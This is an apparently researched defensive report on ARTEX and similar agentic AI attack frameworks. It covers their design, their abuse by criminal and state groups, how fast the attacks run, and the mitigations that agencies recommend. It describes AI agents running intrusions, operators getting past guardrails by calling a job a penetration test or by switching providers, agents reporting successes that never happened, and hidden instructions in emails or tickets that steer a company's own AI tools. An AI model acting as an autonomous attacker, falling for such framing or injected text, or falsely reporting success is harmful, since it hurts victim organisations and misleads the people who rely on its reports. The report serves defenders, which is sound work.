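# Defending against ARTEX and other AI attack frameworks: the 2026 guidance from Mandiant and Google

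## What Mandiant and Google published, and the attacks it addresses

An agentic offensive framework is software that lets AI agents plan and carry out a cyberattack with little human input. The agents run on a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, and the framework supplies hacking tools and records what the agents have already tried. Developers generally offer such frameworks for penetration testing, meaning authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems to find weaknesses. ARTEX, the most widely deployed of them, is open source and appeared in July 2026, and criminals and state-backed spies were using it within weeks.

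Organisations hire Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, when they find an intruder in their network. The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks the attackers themselves. Their joint advice on AI attack frameworks is Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a blog post by eight authors, including Aurora Blum, David Mainor and Matthew McWhirt. The post is dated 30 October 2026, though later references often give 2 November. Its stated purpose is "remediation guidance" against "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". Remediation means shutting an attacker out and repairing whatever let the attacker in.

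The introduction starts from a September 2026 report in which GTIG described the more advanced attackers as beginning to move from basic prompting to agentic workflows. In an agentic workflow, the attacker hands the task to the model instead of asking a chatbot for help with a script and then running it personally. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), published the same month, makes the same distinction, describing the model in such attacks as "a participant rather than an advisor". It also reports that attackers were already deploying HexStrike, an older framework, so ARTEX did not take Google by surprise.

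The alerts and articles that cite the post convey Google's view of the attacks but little or nothing of its individual recommendations. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists the post as a resource for defenders without summarising it. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) cites it on extortion gangs' use of frameworks, and *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026) cites it on the withdrawal of the ARTEX code. The specific measures they report come from other bodies, mainly CISA. Some of those measures probably match what Mandiant and GTIG recommend, since incident responders share a body of practice, but that is a guess, and credit for each measure belongs to whoever published it.

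### The stages of an intrusion and of a response

Security specialists divide an intrusion into steps, and most advice about intrusions assumes the reader knows them. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) uses a common version of these steps to sort what investigators have seen ARTEX do.

The intruder starts with reconnaissance, mapping the target's internet-facing systems and looking for flaws in them. The intruder then gains initial access, for example through a faulty web application or with stolen credentials (passwords, keys or anything else that proves an identity to a computer), and establishes a foothold, which is a lasting way back in, such as a hidden program on a server or an extra login. Next is privilege escalation, where the intruder goes from an ordinary account to an administrator's powers. The intruder then does reconnaissance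 again, inside the network. In one case in the FBI's alert, the intruders' tools listed more than 110,000 entries in a victim's directory of users and machines. In lateral movement, the intruder spreads from the first compromised system to others. Many intrusions end in exfiltration, the copying of data out of the network, and some in ransomware, which locks the victim's files until the victim pays.

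The sequence is useful to defenders because each step leaves different traces and offers a different chance to interrupt the attack, even though real intrusions skip steps and return to earlier ones.

Defenders see those traces mostly through logs and endpoint sensors. Logs record who did what on a system and when. An endpoint sensor is security software that records activity on a computer and can block it or cut the computer off from the network. A trace that points to a known attacker or tool, such as an IP address or a file name from an earlier case, is called an indicator of compromise. Much of the activity defenders have to watch comes from software rather than people. The accounts, keys and tokens that software uses are called non-human identities, and an intruder who steals one can act as that software.

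After detecting an intrusion, defenders stop it from spreading (containment), for example by isolating a machine or revoking a login. Meanwhile, investigators work out how the intruder got in and how far the intrusion reached. Defenders then remove every foothold, account and stolen credential that the attacker could still use (eradication) and bring systems back into service (restoration). Prepared organisations have an incident-response playbook, a written procedure for who does what, and in which order. Most playbooks depend on people having time to read an alert, confer and decide. Whether they will have that time is now in doubt, because the FBI's alert mentions ARTEX intrusions that went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

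### How ARTEX works

*ARTEX and beyond* (2026), by Cisco's threat-research arm, Talos, summarizes ARTEX's design. An operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents perform them with security tools. The framework records the systems found, their weaknesses and the progress so far in a graph, a web of linked entries, that all the agents share, so one worker's findings can shape what the others do next. The operator has relatively little to do once a task is under way.

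Most of the tools are ordinary. Talos observes that frameworks of this type rely on free scanners that testers have used for years and on commercial services that map the internet or manage leaked passwords. The new part is the layer that chooses a tool, reads its output and decides the next step.

ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the operator connects it to an outside one. The FBI lists Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models among the options, along with DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi from China. On installations that attackers controlled, Chinese models were the most common, mainly the DeepSeek Flash family. The FBI attributes this to their capability at a low price and to a lack of visible guardrails when the operator presents the job as a penetration test. (The FBI calls the agents "super intelligence (SI) agents". In late 2026, US agencies use "SI" for what nearly everyone else calls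 AI.) No single AI company can shut ARTEX down, because an operator blocked by one provider can switch to another provider's model.

Accounts differ on whether ARTEX also handles command and control, the channel an intruder uses to control compromised machines. Poireault describes it as a command-and-control platform. Cisco Talos, which analysed addresses associated with ARTEX, found no traditional command-and-control system built in, although an operator can attach one through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. Talos' account better explains why separate remote-control programs keep appearing on the same servers.

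"Little human input" needs some qualification. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises a detailed case that the security company CrowdStrike published on 29 October. A China-linked group, which CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA, pointed ARTEX at more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. A human operator directed the whole campaign. A hierarchy of agents worked under that operator, sharing what they learned and switching to another path when something blocked them. In one intrusion, the planning alone used roughly 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. According to Poireault, researchers at another company, Check Point, found that such attacks cost only a few hundred dollars, but that the agents still fail and report successes that never happened. One person can now supervise many mediocre attempts at once, which may be enough when there are 200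 targets.

### Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI

The "friends" of Google's title are other frameworks with the same purpose. CISA names four besides ARTEX: Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI.

They differ mainly in how the operator works with them. PentAGI has a web interface that shows the agents' activity and graphs the whole attack chain. Cisco Talos found more than 700 copies of it reachable on the internet. HexStrike plugs into AI programs that the operator may already use, such as the coding assistant Claude Code. Cairn is Chinese-developed, like ARTEX, but older. According to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026), the ARTEX documentation listed Cairn as a design reference. Cairn was also used against aerospace organisations in one of the campaigns in Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), according to Geller's *Agentic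 AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns* (2026). GTIG published that report on 16 November as a follow-up to its October post.

CyberStrikeAI mostly appears alongside ARTEX. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found the two together on 70 hosts (computers reachable at an internet address), and its researcher Silas Cutler concluded that operators seem to run several frameworks side by side. A group that India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, tracks as Crafty Falcon used ARTEX, PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI in one campaign against financial and cryptocurrency businesses, so a defence that recognises only ARTEX would have missed part of it.

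### Release, abuse and withdrawal

A developer who goes by Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July 2026, according to YAC News, which cites Censys for the date. (Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, puts the release in August, but the FBI and Talos also say July.) Within ten weeks it had an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark. The FBI dates malicious use to August or earlier, so abuse began within a few weeks of the release.

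Two campaigns made ARTEX notorious. From late September to early October, an attacker used it with Anthropic's Claude against South Korean financial institutions and took personal information on about 67,000 people. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker motivated by money. Later in October, Microsoft linked ARTEX to a compromise of ConnectWise, whose software other companies use to manage their IT, and attributed the compromise to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. The extent of the damage to ConnectWise's customers is unclear. The FBI writes that the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", meaning the customers' separate cloud environments, while YAC News describes only attempted sign-ins at that many customer accounts.

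More groups have since used ARTEX. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), published on 25 November, names six that have abused the framework, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet. Microsoft uses "Typhoon" in the names of Chinese groups and "Sleet" in those of North Korean groups. It says ARTEX accelerates the groups' existing workflows, which is consistent with experienced intruders adding the tool to their usual methods. Greig reports that Amazon found China-linked groups stealing the keys that give paying customers access to AI models, then using those keys to run agents that searched for more keys.

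On 8 October Autumn-27 said in a statement that the attacks had nothing to do with the author and that ARTEX was for learning, research and authorised testing. Autumn-27 also said the project would receive no more updates and would become closed source. The public code disappeared from GitHub at about the same time.

The withdrawal came too late to have much effect, because anyone who had downloaded the code still had it, and its open-source licence let others legally modify and republish it. An English translation went up the same day the original came down, as The Hacker News (2026) reports in *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway*. ReversingLabs, a company that specialises in software supply chains, sorted 184 compiled samples into 11 families of forks (independently maintained copies, some under new names). There is also a paid edition, ARTEX PRO. YAC News notes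 that the FBI and Google both mention it without naming a seller.

Some people running these copies have exposed their own computers to attack. A Cloud Security Alliance research note of 6 November, which YAC News summarises, describes a prebuilt ARTEX package with a hidden backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. Users had downloaded the package about 9,000 times, and 62 internet-facing installations were running it in early November, although the Alliance found no public report of anyone using the backdoor. Legitimate security teams that try out ARTEX on their own networks may also be giving outsiders access.

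### Counting the consoles

Nobody knows how many people use ARTEX, but researchers can count consoles, the web pages from which operators run it. Each operator has to host a console, and many leave theirs open to the public internet.

The FBI reports over 1,600 exposed consoles in early November. Greig attributes this figure to Censys, but Censys published 1,465, according to Lake (2026) in *ARTEX*. A later scan might explain the difference. Poireault writes that about 650 of the 1,465 hosts were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, which leaves roughly 815 that look like separate deployments. Around a tenth of the 1,465 also ran at least one other program that Censys classes as a threat.

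A month later, people were citing a count of 8,427 consoles from the security company Intezer. Its researchers had searched stored internet scans from 1 June to 24 November for the small icon that a browser shows on the console's tab. Every build of ARTEX has the same icon, so the search also finds renamed forks. Of the 8,427 consoles, 7,596 first appeared after the original code was withdrawn. Fewer than 10 new consoles appeared each week in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the withdrawal.

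Censys counted the consoles online at about one moment, whereas Intezer's total includes all those that had appeared over almost six months, half of which stayed reachable for eight days or less. At Intezer's weekly rates, its running total would already have passed 4,000 by the time Censys reported 1,465. It is fairer to compare the Censys figure with the roughly 4,200 consoles that Intezer found online in the last week of its data. That is nearly three times as many within three weeks, so the growth looks real even if differences in method account for part of it.

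Neither number is a count of attackers. Intezer identified consoles by IP address, so a console that moved to a new server counts twice, and The Hacker News cautions that many belong to researchers and professional testers. Both methods also miss consoles behind a firewall, and the FBI thinks the true number of deployments is likely to be significantly higher. The withdrawal did not necessarily cause the surge, because ARTEX became famous in October and publicity alone could have produced much of it.

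### Official advice since the post

Government agencies have issued their own warnings and advice since Mandiant and GTIG published theirs. The main ones so far:

- 4 November 2026: CERT-In warns Indian financial and cryptocurrency organisations about Crafty Falcon's use of ARTEX and other AI tools.
- 13 November 2026: the FBI issues a flash alert on ARTEX, with the techniques that investigators have observed in each phase of an intrusion, indicators of compromise and recommended mitigations.
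- 30 November 2026: CISA, with a contribution from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, publishes its alert on agentic offensive frameworks in general and reports "numerous incidents" at US federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Email subscribers received it on 1 December.
- 5 December 2026: the FBI makes a further announcement on the subject.

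## How fast the attacks run and how long defenders have

The three-hour figure in the FBI's alert appears to come from Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), a 21 October post about Storm-0940, the group behind the ConnectWise compromise. The FBI gives the same footnote for the figure and the compromise, so the alert's cases probably all come from Microsoft.

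### What investigators have timed

*Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports Microsoft's finding that the group went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in less than three hours "in multiple instances", a phrase that doesn't specify how many. Most of the group's targeting failed, and the figure excludes those attempts. Because the time is measured from first targeting, part of it probably passed before the group got in, when a victim has little to notice, so defenders probably had even less time than the figure suggests.

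*From Prompting to Autonomy*, GTIG's September report published by Google, describes an attack from the second quarter of 2026, before the release of ARTEX. A financially motivated attacker broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and used it as a base for stealing credentials. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker built a framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions for the agents. The agents fixed their own errors and switched IP addresses without an operator. Their traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so it looked legitimate.

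Planning, building and running that campaign took under six hours, according to Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk*. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that the thousands of stolen credentials belonged to third parties. The six-hour figure comes from a single incident and excludes the original break-in. GTIG said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets, so a person presumably still made some of the decisions.

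*ARTEX Intrusions*, by Huntress, a security company that monitors its customers' computers, reports more than 270 commands in an hour during intrusions where the attacker used ARTEX. Its summary doesn't give the number of cases. A person who reads each result before typing the next command would struggle to keep up that pace. A prepared script could do so easily, so the rate alone does not prove that an AI agent was at work, and the traces ARTEX leaves behind are better evidence.

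Two other companies have published slower cases. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case investigated by Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In under 10 hours, the attacker's agents got in through a public programming interface and took administrator credentials, then the keys to the victim's cloud AI services. Unit 42 thinks several teams of human testers would have needed around two weeks. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a case from Sygnia, an incident-response company, in which a lone attacker did weeks of work in 72 hours. Both comparisons with human attackers are estimates, because nobody repeated the attacks without AI.

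### The baseline from 2025

The best source of comparison data on human-led intrusions is Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Attackers were already using AI for reconnaissance and to write deceptive messages and malware, but Mandiant does not regard AI as the direct cause of that year's breaches.

Dwell time, the report's best-known number, is how long an intruder is in a network before anyone notices. The global median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. For espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities, the 2025 median was 122 days.

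The 14-day and three-hour figures measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show how much faster agents are than people. Dwell time depends on how long victims take to notice an intruder, whereas Microsoft measured how long the attacker took to gain control. A human intruder could have gained administrator access by the first evening and then gone unnoticed for two weeks.

Dwell time shows that many organisations would not have started responding before a three-hour attack was over. In 2025 the victims themselves were first to detect the intrusion in only 52% of Mandiant's cases. An outside party told them in 34%, and the attackers did in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases the attackers told them 44% of the time, and a faster approval procedure would not have helped an organisation that learned of the intrusion from a ransom note.

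Criminals who specialise in getting into networks often pass their access to a second group, which carries out the ransomware attack or the theft. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives the median time to this hand-off as 22 seconds in 2025, compared with more than eight hours in 2022. That is far shorter than any interval in the ARTEX cases. The time fell because the first group had begun installing the second group's malware during the initial infection, so the hand-off no longer had to wait for a sale. Mandiant advises defenders to treat routine malware alerts as urgent and to clean up the affected machine before the second group starts work.

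### Three kinds of speed

"Machine speed" can refer to at least three different things, and each puts pressure on a different part of the defence.

The time between a patch's release and the first attack on the flaw it fixes limits how long defenders can take to install it. Kutscher estimates that the mean for 2025 was minus seven days, so on average attackers began exploiting a flaw a week before its patch came out. A few flaws that attackers exploited secretly for months could have lowered this mean considerably, so the typical interval may be longer. Faster patching can't prevent attacks that come before the patch, but it still helps against flaws that attackers start exploiting afterward. AI may also be shortening this interval, but the cases above are poor evidence for it. The attacker in Unit 42's case needed no previously unknown flaw, and Storm-0940 used stolen credentials to reach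 ConnectWise's customers.

The time between an attacker first gaining access and taking control limits how long defenders have to detect and contain the attack. This is the interval that agents most clearly shorten, because they read one tool's output and start the next step at once. The FBI says ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, which may trigger alerts, but defenders then have little time to coordinate before the attacker has finished.

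Attacking many victims at once strains investigation and recovery, which depend on a limited supply of skilled people. Storm-0940 used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations, according to *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026). Microsoft did not say how many of the 2,250 ConnectWise customer environments the group compromised, only that it found follow-on activity in "multiple" of them. The supplier still has to warn every customer and tell each one whether it was affected. Attacks on this scale do not require AI. In 2021 the REvil ransomware gang hit around 1,500 businesses through 60 direct customers of the software company Kaseya, according to The Record.

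Reports of the ConnectWise attack often quote a rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, which Kapko gives as the peak rate of failed logins in a password-guessing campaign just before the compromise. Over four days the group made more than 151,000 failed attempts on 327 accounts at eight organisations, an average of about 26 a minute. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that none succeeded. Greig reports that nearly 98% of the activity consisted of lockout responses, so guessing faster was useless because the accounts had already locked automatically after too many wrong guesses. The group got further with stolen application credentials, which let it sign in as the ConnectWise application without any user's password. Microsoft also uses the 2,900 figure for the attempts on the 2,250 customer environments, so either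 the two operations peaked at the same rate or the figure for one has been mistakenly applied to the other.

### A worked response

At Huntress' rate of 270 commands an hour, the intruder issues one about every 13 seconds. If an analyst waits 30 minutes for permission to disconnect a server, the intruder issues about 135 more commands.

Approval is only one of the delays. The table shows a possible response at a reasonably well-staffed organisation during working hours. The durations are illustrative assumptions.

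| Step | Assumed duration | Time since the first suspicious event | Commands issued during the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert: security software flags the event | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 45 |
| Triage: an analyst opens the alert and judges it real | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 90 |
| Escalation: the analyst reaches whoever leads the response | 20 minutes | 50 minutes | 90 |
| Approval: the system's owner accepts the interruption | 30 minutes | 80 minutes | 135 |
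| Action: staff isolate the machine and revoke the login | 10 minutes | 90 minutes | 45 |

The defenders' whole response chain takes 90 minutes, and the intruder issues about 405 commands in that time. In a three-hour attack, the defenders therefore succeed only if the first event that triggers an alert comes in the first half. If the attacker scans from outside for an hour and then triggers an alert on the way in, the defenders act at two and a half hours, with 30 minutes to spare. If the first alert comes 100 minutes into the attack, they act ten minutes too late. Removing the approval step would let them act in time in the second case, which is the main argument for automatic containment.

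At night, triage can matter more than any other step. If nobody opens the alert for six hours, the time approval takes hardly matters. Microsoft makes a similar point, noting that agents work around the clock, including weekends and holidays.

The calculation combines Huntress' rate with Microsoft's duration, which come from different intrusions. Commands also vary widely in importance. Many fail or repeat earlier ones, and one that resets an administrator's password matters more than a hundred that list files. Defenders may still have time after three hours, because Microsoft measured the time to privileged access, not to theft or encryption. Unit 42's attacker was active for most of 10 hours, so defenders who acted in the sixth hour could still have interrupted the attack, though they would have had more to clean up because the agents were setting up overlapping ways to get back in.

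Real responses can take much longer than 90 minutes, especially when containment means shutting down a service customers depend on. Kapko dates Storm-0940's move against ConnectWise to the day after the password guessing ended, which makes it 15 October. ConnectWise issued an advisory on 17 October and suspended its Cloud Backup service, according to Kovar (2026) in *ConnectWise CTO*. That gap is about two days, but the start is uncertain because Burke (2026), in *ConnectWise CTO Sees ‘Light At End Of Tunnel’*, wrote on 19 October that the company had begun investigating five days earlier, a day before Microsoft's date for the attack. The suspension affected several thousand IT service providers and lasted until 28 October. Given that disruption, few companies would let an analyst make the decision alone in half an hour.

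### Are these cases typical?

The published timings are probably not typical. Most come from companies that sell security products or services, which have good reason to publish their most alarming cases. None of these companies gives a median for AI-run intrusions to compare with Mandiant's 14 days. Microsoft's three-hour figure covers the successes of a group that mostly failed.

Fast intrusions may also be detected first, so some slow ones may not have been found yet. An agent that issues hundreds of commands an hour is easy to notice, but an intruder who uses one sparingly could stay hidden for months. At the 122-day median for espionage, an intrusion that began on 1 August, a few days after the release of ARTEX, would be detected on 1 December.

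Three hours is also achievable for a skilled human team. Particle.news' *Microsoft Links China-Linked Storm-1175 to Fast Zero-Day Exploits* summarises Microsoft's findings on a criminal group that went from exploiting unpatched flaws to deploying ransomware within hours. The group used familiar methods, such as creating new administrator accounts and using remote-management tools.

More attackers can probably now work at that pace, and against more targets. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told The Hacker News that criminals will "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". If he is right, fast attacks will become more common.

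Mandiant recommends realistic attack exercises that measure how long the security team takes to detect and respond. An organisation can use the results to replace the assumed durations in the table with its own. The test would be fairer on a Saturday night than on a Tuesday morning.

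## Removing weaknesses before an attack

Agents mostly exploit old weaknesses. CISA writes that agentic offensive frameworks increase the speed and scale of attacks but don't change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agrees, and *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes its observation that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". An organisation that removes these weaknesses in advance depends less on reacting in time to stop a three-hour attack.

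Mandiant's general hardening guide, published by Google and not specific to ARTEX, begins with identifying, enumerating and hardening external-facing systems. It then covers the most valuable internal systems, lateral movement, exposed credentials and the pipelines that build and release software. CISA and the FBI also start with internet-facing systems in their advice on agentic attacks. Mandiant's advice on UNC3944, a criminal group better known as Scattered Spider, is also published by Google. It acknowledges that carrying out every recommendation will generally have some effect on normal operations, and suggests starting with a few priority areas.

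### Systems that face the internet

*Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), the FBI's announcement of 5 December, recommends an inventory of every internet-facing application, including peripheral ones such as supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, legacy services and applications that individual business units built for themselves. The FBI had warned in its November alert that ARTEX excels at finding and exploiting these systems.

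Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that obscurity no longer protects anyone. As Zorz summarises it, skilled human attackers were scarce and kept to high-value targets, so everyone else faced only uniform automated scanning. Agents are cheap enough to comb through an ordinary company's old programming interfaces, forgotten subdomains and archived copies of its website. Roth's remedy is "defensive minimalism", which means removing everything attackers can reach except the capabilities people need.

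A company can build much of its inventory from the same sources attackers use. The FBI found that attackers use Certificate Transparency data, the public record of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A company can search this record for its own domain names. Finding out who is responsible for an old portal is often harder. Todd's *FBI ARTEX Alert* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, who wants every internet-facing application to have a named owner and recurring tests of its logins and permissions. Black Duck sells application-security testing, so the advice on testing suits its business, but a company can name owners without buying a product.

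Organizations can take systems they don't need offline. For the rest, the FBI recommends restricting administration interfaces, the pages and services staff use to control a system, to trusted networks or dedicated access routes. This includes the interfaces for cloud consoles, network devices and backup platforms. In ARTEX intrusions, attackers got in with weak administrator credentials and with passwords that developers had left in website code sent to every visitor's browser. These credentials are much less useful to attackers who can't reach the login page.

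The FBI also advises turning off basic authentication for publishing and deploying software where it isn't required. With basic authentication, a program sends a username and password with each request, with no second check. Attackers using ARTEX have abused a deployment interface in Microsoft's Azure cloud to run their own commands.

Phishing-resistant login protects people's accounts. Microsoft lists credential attacks among the workflows that ARTEX accelerates, and the FBI found scripts on attackers' servers for password spraying, which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. CISA recommends phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, such as a passkey or a hardware key. The user's device answers a challenge with a response that works only for the genuine site, so the user has no code to give an impostor. CISA also says organisations should eliminate legacy authentication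 methods. An old mail protocol that accepts a password alone would let an attacker bypass the passkey, and some of the scripts the FBI found tested login mechanisms on Exchange mail servers.

None of these measures stops an intruder who signs in as a piece of software, as Storm-0940 did at ConnectWise after failing to guess passwords.

### Limiting what an intruder can reach

Under the principle of least privilege, each account has only the permissions its work requires. CISA applies this to people, public-facing appliances and service principals, the identities that applications use to sign in to Microsoft's cloud. Restricting permissions limits what an agent can do with a stolen credential, for example to reading a single folder. The FBI reports that ARTEX worked out what stolen Azure credentials could do, using checks that took less than a second each. Intruders also launched new cloud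 machines with powerful roles attached.

An organisation's own AI tools need limits too. Attackers can hide instructions in an email, an invoice or a customer ticket, and a tool that reads the text may carry them out. The FBI advises that any internal system that reads untrusted outside information should be unable to make payments, modify records or change settings without human validation. This restriction has to be part of the system's design, so telling the model to ignore suspicious instructions would not satisfy the advice.

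Segmentation divides a network so that machines in one part can connect to another only where their work requires it. In the FBI's cases, intruders set up remote control on internal database servers and then tried to reach domain controllers, the servers that manage a Windows network's accounts. Segmentation between these two groups of servers would have blocked some of the routes between them. It does less against stolen cloud credentials, because an intruder can cross a boundary by using an account that can sign in on both sides.

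Endpoint protection blocked the attempts on the domain controllers. Todd concludes that controls worked where organisations had deployed them and that the agents looked for gaps in coverage. The FBI's account supports this, since the intruders had listed the Windows machines without CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor.

Even if 98% of 5,000 machines have a sensor, 100 do not, and the agent needs only one of them. Defenders can find the missing machines by comparing the sensor's list with the company directory and the network's record of assigned addresses. Printers, VPN appliances and some old equipment can't run a sensor, so defenders have to protect them with network segmentation.

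Gaps also hamper the investigation after an attack. In a 2023 investigation of a break-in, CISA (2023) could not determine whether the intruders had accessed, altered or copied proprietary information, because it had limited network sensor coverage and the organisation had not clearly defined where its data was.

### Which flaws to fix first

Large organisations have more known flaws than they can fix at once. Many rank them by severity, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The base score describes the flaw itself and does not reflect what an intruder could reach from the affected machine. The FBI recommends "eliminating exposures that sit directly on paths to critical systems and sensitive data" instead of just working down a severity list because, it says, AI-run attacks rapidly chain several low-level misconfigurations into administrator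 control, and each of these would be near the bottom of the list, if it appeared at all.

Patching still matters. According to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, GTIG and Mandiant found one framework exploiting already-patched flaws without human input. Organisations that had installed the patches were safe from those exploits, but many are slow to patch. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, cites Verizon's 2026 breach report, which came out before ARTEX. It found that about 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, and that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43.

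However, patches can't fix everything in the FBI's alert. Todd points out that several of the entry points it lists, such as missing authentication, leaked VPN configurations and passwords left in code, are not unpatched CVEs (flaws in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Hogue-Spears says "no vendor ships a patch" for a password that a company's own developers leave in its code.

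#### CISA's deadlines

CISA's Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, issued to US civilian federal agencies on 10 June 2026, moves part of the way from prioritizing vulnerabilities by severity to prioritizing them by attack path. In its announcement, CISA (2026) told agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities rapidly and defer action on lower-risk ones. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) describes this as a move from CVSS scores to real-world risk. CISA's alert on agentic frameworks now offers the directive to everyone as a way to set priorities.

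The deadline for fixing each flaw depends on four yes-or-no questions. Is it in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue? Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network? Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from reconnaissance through exploitation? Does the attack give them total, rather than partial, control of the software? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all sixteen combinations of answers, which reduce to the following.

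| Deadline | Flaws in the KEV catalogue | Flaws not in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a forensic check | Total control, and the system is exposed or the attack automatable | None |
| 3 days | Partial control, exposed and automatable | Total control, exposed and automatable |
| 14 days | All others | Exposed, and either automatable or total control, but not both |
| 60 days | None | Automatable but not exposed, or exposed with partial control and not automatable |
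| Next scheduled upgrade | None | Neither exposed nor automatable |

The forensic check is there because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who got in before it was applied. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that the deadlines also depend on the circumstances. For example, an agency has three days to fix an uncatalogued flaw that gives total control of an exposed server if attackers can automate the attack. If the agency takes the server off the internet, it has 60 days.

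CISA publishes answers to three of the questions for individual flaws, but each organisation must work out for itself which systems are exposed. Synack's *BOD 26-04 Makes Exploitability the Priority Signal* argues that ordinary scanners can't determine this and that organisations need to track their exposure continuously. Synack sells security testing, but the directive itself requires agencies to keep identifying and tagging the assets that outsiders can reach, so they can't avoid some continuous checking.

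The directive doesn't bind private companies, although it will affect many suppliers. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's approval programme for cloud services, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026.

BOD 26-04 has two gaps from the FBI's point of view. Its criteria include whether outsiders can reach a system, but not where an intruder could go from there. It also ranks only catalogued flaws, so it sets no deadline for fixing a carelessly granted permission or a password left in a company's own code.

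#### The case for mapping paths

An attack path is a chain of weaknesses, logins and permissions that leads from a foothold to something valuable. SpecterOps sells BloodHound Enterprise, a product for finding such paths, so its argument for finding them also promotes its product. Kohler (2026), in *The FBI ARTEX Advisory and the Paths to Your Critical Systems*, argues that agents can map the paths through an organisation's identities in hours and that defenders should map and cut them first. SpecterOps advertises that fixing a single "choke point" removes thousands of paths.

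SpecterOps (2025) also warns against protecting only the most powerful administrator accounts, because an attacker can do devastating damage to critical assets without that much control. The FBI gives similar advice about attack paths and has no mapping product to sell, which makes the principle more credible but doesn't show whether a particular product is worth the price.

A small invented example shows how the two orders differ. A manufacturer has four problems:

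- Its supplier portal shows an old configuration file to anyone who asks for it.
- The file contains a key to the server that builds the company's software, and the key never expires.
- The build server's account can read the customer database, although it has no need to.
- A laboratory computer has a flaw with a severity score of 9.1 that gives total control. The computer is on an isolated network, the flaw isn't in the KEV catalogue and attackers can't reliably automate the attack.

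A tester might rate the portal, key and permission problems at 4 or 5 out of 10 each, so a list sorted by severity puts the laboratory computer first. Under BOD 26-04, the fix for the computer's flaw can wait until the next scheduled upgrade. The directive sets no deadline for the other problems because none of them is a catalogued flaw.

Together, these weaknesses let an agent fetch the file, use the key and copy the customer database. If each step independently succeeds 80% of the time, the whole chain works in about 51% of attempts (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). To exploit the laboratory computer, an intruder must first get onto the isolated network. If the chance of that is 2%, the chain is about 25 times as likely to succeed, and it leads to data worth stealing. These probabilities are guesses, but the chain would still be the greater risk if its steps were much less likely to succeed.

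The manufacturer has to break only one link to stop this attack. Deleting the file takes minutes, but anyone who has already copied it still has the key. Replacing the key makes those copies useless. Removing the unnecessary permission may be better still, because if four other routes reach the database through the same account, this one change blocks all five.

#### Where the maps fall short

A map of attack paths will leave out any system missing from the inventory it is based on. That could be a forgotten portal, or a critical database if the organisation hasn't established where its data is, as in CISA's 2023 case. Tools that read directories and cloud permissions are good at finding who can control what, but they can easily miss a password in a web page or a logical error in a company's own application.

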